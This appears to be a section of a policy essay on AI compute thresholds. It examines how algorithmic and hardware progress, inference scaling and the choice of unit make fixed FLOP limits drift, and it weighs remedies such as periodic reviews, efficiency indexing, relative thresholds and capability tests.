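A regulator who knew chip prices exactly could still have little idea what a compute threshold will mean in three years, because algorithmic progress is far more uncertain than hardware prices. Epoch AI's 90% range implies that three years of hardware progress multiply the operations a dollar buys by 2.5 to 4.6. Ho and colleagues' range implies that three years of algorithmic progress multiply the value of each operation by 6 to 147.

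The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is more than three years old. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 using about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵. This is consistent with Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

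### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs have two effects. An "access effect" lets more developers train a model of a given ability, including small developers who could not afford it before. A "performance effect" lets every developer, including the richest, train a better model with the same budget. Large developers therefore tend to reach new abilities before smaller ones do.

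A hypothetical leading company starts with 100 times as much compute as a small one. The small company keeps its budget constant, while the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year for both and hardware follows Epoch AI's trend, after three years the small company can do about 89 times as much as before, nearly what the leader could do at the start. The leader can do about 1,700 times as much as before, so the gap between them has grown from 100-fold to about 1,900-fold.

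The example assumes that everyone gets the same algorithms. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and if some methods work best at large scale, small developers gain less from them even once they are public. Secrecy and dependence on scale would both slow the spread of abilities and widen the leader's advantage.

These effects call for different rules. Pilz, Heim and Brown want the largest developers to test for new dangers and share what they learn, because they will usually encounter them first. A compute threshold can identify those developers if it rises with the frontier. They also want governments to prepare defences for when many people can build models with the same dangerous abilities. A threshold meant to catch every such model would have to fall each year, and would eventually cover more developers than anyone could supervise.

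A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore tracks neither a constant level of ability nor the compute of the largest developers. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a threshold tied to a constant level of ability would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. One that rose fourfold a year with the largest developers' compute would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 144 times as high. Anyone revising the threshold first has to decide which of the two it should track.

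### More computing for each answer

Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability when models answered immediately. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and they do better on hard problems when they write more. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that if this use of compute keeps growing, it could derail the approach of governing AI through training thresholds. A system's abilities would depend partly on how much compute its user uses for each task, which a regulator could not determine from the training total.

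The extra computing can be large. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10¹⁶ to write 100,000. The longer answer would take one H100 about 50 seconds at 40% utilisation and cost about four cents at the October transaction price. Four cents an answer is too much for a free chatbot, but a laboratory trying to solve a research problem could easily afford it.

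A model's total inference compute can also exceed its training compute. Each token takes about a third as many operations in inference as in training, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens, or 47 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 470 million answers of 100,000 tokens each.

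It is hard to say how much of the faster progress since reasoning models appeared came from inference, because companies were also using much more reinforcement learning by then, as Epoch AI notes. A measure built from the WeirdML benchmark, where models get only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks.

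METR researchers offer a related explanation for the gap between OpenAI's loss curve and the capability indexes. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that gains in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely moves. If they are right, a loss limit and a training cap would both miss this kind of progress.

Ord distinguishes between inference that serves users and inference that a developer uses to train its next model. The European rules already count some of the inference used for training, such as generating private synthetic data. A training total can't include inference that serves users, because it happens after training ends.

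Heavier use of inference weakens training thresholds but makes chips more important. Someone who steals the weights of a model that needs a lot of inference still has to find the hardware to run it well. Counting chips, or all the operations they perform, automatically includes inference. But it also includes every ordinary customer's request, so a limit on total compute restricts harmless use too.

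### What each kind of limit holds fixed

Drift also depends on the unit negotiators choose for a limit. In the table below, "effective compute" means operations multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since the limit began. The table assumes, in round figures, that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year.

| Limit | What stays fixed | Effective compute after three years |
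|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP for each training run | Operations | 27 times the original |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Combined speed | 27 times |
| A top speed for each chip, for a buyer with a constant budget | Speed per chip | 74 times |
| 1,000 chips of any model, replaced by the newest | Number of chips | 158 times |
| 15% of the compute of a company that doubles its total each year | Proportion | 216 times |

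A limit set as a fixed total of operations changes in meaning only as algorithms improve, so it is one of the most stable limits in the table, but it does not count experiments or inference. A limit in H100-equivalents covers all uses of the chips. It caps the work they can do in a year but not the total, because the owner can keep running them.

Counting physical chips is much worse. NVIDIA's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, an average gain of about 1.8-fold a year. An owner who keeps replacing 1,000 old chips with 1,000 new ones therefore gains from both better hardware and better algorithms. Negotiators can account for the hardware gains by counting in H100-equivalents instead.

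A speed limit for each chip doesn't limit how many chips someone can buy, so as prices fall, buyers can make up for slow chips by buying more. Officials also tend to raise such limits when ordinary products reach them, as the US government did with computers in the 1990s. The figure of 74 assumes that permitted chips get cheaper as quickly as the best ones do.

The share has a different weakness, because it grows with the company. Take a company with a million H100-equivalents that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%, or from 640,000 to 150,000. If its total doubles every year, research has 300,000 after one year and 600,000 after two, almost as many as before the cut. In general,

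years to regain the old amount = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

which gives 2.1 years if compute doubles each year. At the fourfold growth that OpenAI had in 2024 and 2025, it gives just over one year.

Without the cap, the company would have had 2.56 million H100-equivalents for research after two years, so the cap still cuts its research compute by more than three quarters. The 216-fold figure also overstates the drift, since a company with less research compute would probably find better algorithms more slowly. Capping research's share of compute can therefore slow a company relative to its own plans for as long as the cap applies, but it can't hold research at a known level. To do that, a treaty would also need an absolute limit, in operations or H100-equivalents.

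### Reviews at fixed intervals

The simplest remedy is to review the number regularly. At threefold a year, a limit loosens 27-fold between reviews three years apart, threefold between annual reviews and 1.3-fold between quarterly ones. Drafters who can't arrange frequent reviews could start with a stricter number. If they thought 10²⁵ FLOP was dangerous today and expected to review the limit in two years, they would set it at about 1.1 × 10²⁴. For most of those two years, the limit would forbid models they considered safe.

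Reviews are also a weak point in a commitment, because a party that regrets its promise can try to get the threshold changed instead of breaking the promise. A failure to agree on a new threshold may be enough, since the old one usually stays in force and becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. SB 27's exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP would likewise cover more capable models over time if legislators left it unchanged.

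A treaty could reverse this default by lowering the limit on a schedule unless the parties agreed to keep it. The limit might be 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027, 3.3 × 10²⁴ in 2028 and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2029. Any government that wanted a looser limit would then have to ask for one openly, and rivals could refuse. But if the schedule were based on a wrong forecast, the limit could become so strict that a party would prefer to withdraw.

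### Indexing the limit to efficiency

An index would replace the forecast with a measurement. If E is the improvement in algorithms since the limit began,

new limit = original limit ÷ E

This leaves officials less room for bargaining, but they would have to agree on E. If the limit started at 10²⁵ FLOP, three years at Patel and Han's rate would lower it to 1.5 × 10²⁴. Three years at the rumoured tenfold rate would lower it to 10²², 150 times lower than at Patel and Han's rate.

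The companies that the limit would restrict have the best data, and they have a reason to understate their progress. Davidson asks them to publish efficiency measurements at constant compute. They may well refuse. When METR wrote a report on Anthropic's research, Anthropic required it to remove information that could speed up competitors.

A public experiment like Patel and Han's would be a partial substitute. Each year, a neutral laboratory could train models with the best published methods and measure how much compute they needed to reach a fixed score. A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes one H100 about seven hours at 40% utilisation, so the test would be cheap to repeat and easy for rivals to check. The test would lag behind secret methods and might miss gains that appear only at large scale, so an index based on it would probably fall too slowly. However, no company could keep the index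 high by withholding data.

An indexed limit becomes harder to enforce as it falls. A hundred hidden H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If indexing cut that limit to a third each year, it would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, and the same chips could reach it in about 43 days. Inspectors would have to find much smaller sites each year just to keep the limit's meaning constant.

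The reward for cheating also grows, because better methods accumulate while the limit keeps them out of use. If an indexed limit had fallen for three years, a government that went back to 10²⁵ FLOP would release a 27-fold increase all at once, whereas a fixed limit releases the same progress gradually.

Larsen and colleagues think there is still a case for limits despite this build-up. They argue that a later burst is harmful overall only if it outweighs the time gained, and that officials could lift a limit in small steps. They would much prefer a rule that also restricted work on better algorithms, but that would again raise the problem of policing research.

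### Limits relative to the largest models

A rule could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known model. This threshold would rise automatically as the largest model's training compute grew, and would keep the number of covered models manageable. It suits duties meant for frontier models, such as testing for abilities that nobody has seen before.

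A threshold that rises with the largest training run would also stop covering some models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone build a weapon, it could still do so after the largest run had reached 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold had risen to 10²⁶. The largest model also may not be the most advanced. One developer could raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP with a single inefficient training run, and most of 2026's Claude models would then fall below it.

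A relative cap gives almost no protection, because a company that broke it by training a much larger model would raise the limit for everybody else. Rivals could agree to one only if they froze the comparison at a set date, which would make it a fixed total again.

### Adding tests of capability

Heim and Koessler suggest using compute only as an initial filter to decide which models to test. This reduces the damage from an outdated threshold, as long as the threshold is low enough to include the dangerous models. Tests can also show when a threshold needs to change. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP does as well as the 10²⁵ FLOP models that the rule was written for, the regulator has direct evidence of the drift and doesn't need to estimate its annual rate.

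The tests need a compute budget of their own. A model that fails a task with 1,000 tokens may succeed with 100,000, so a result means little unless the tester records how much compute the model used. The budget will also go out of date as inference gets cheaper. A regulator who wants to know what users could do with a model next year has to test it with more compute than most users can afford today.

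Adding capability tests ties a commitment more closely to danger but makes it easier to dispute. Two governments can often agree on whether a site contains 10,000 chips, but they are less likely to agree on whether a model could help design a weapon, especially if one of them chose the test questions. They could limit disputes by fixing the consequence in advance, for example by dividing the compute limit by three whenever a model below it passes an agreed test for dangerous capabilities. A government could then delay a tightening only by disputing a particular test result, and the other could rerun the test if it had access to the model. Loosening the limit could require both governments' consent.
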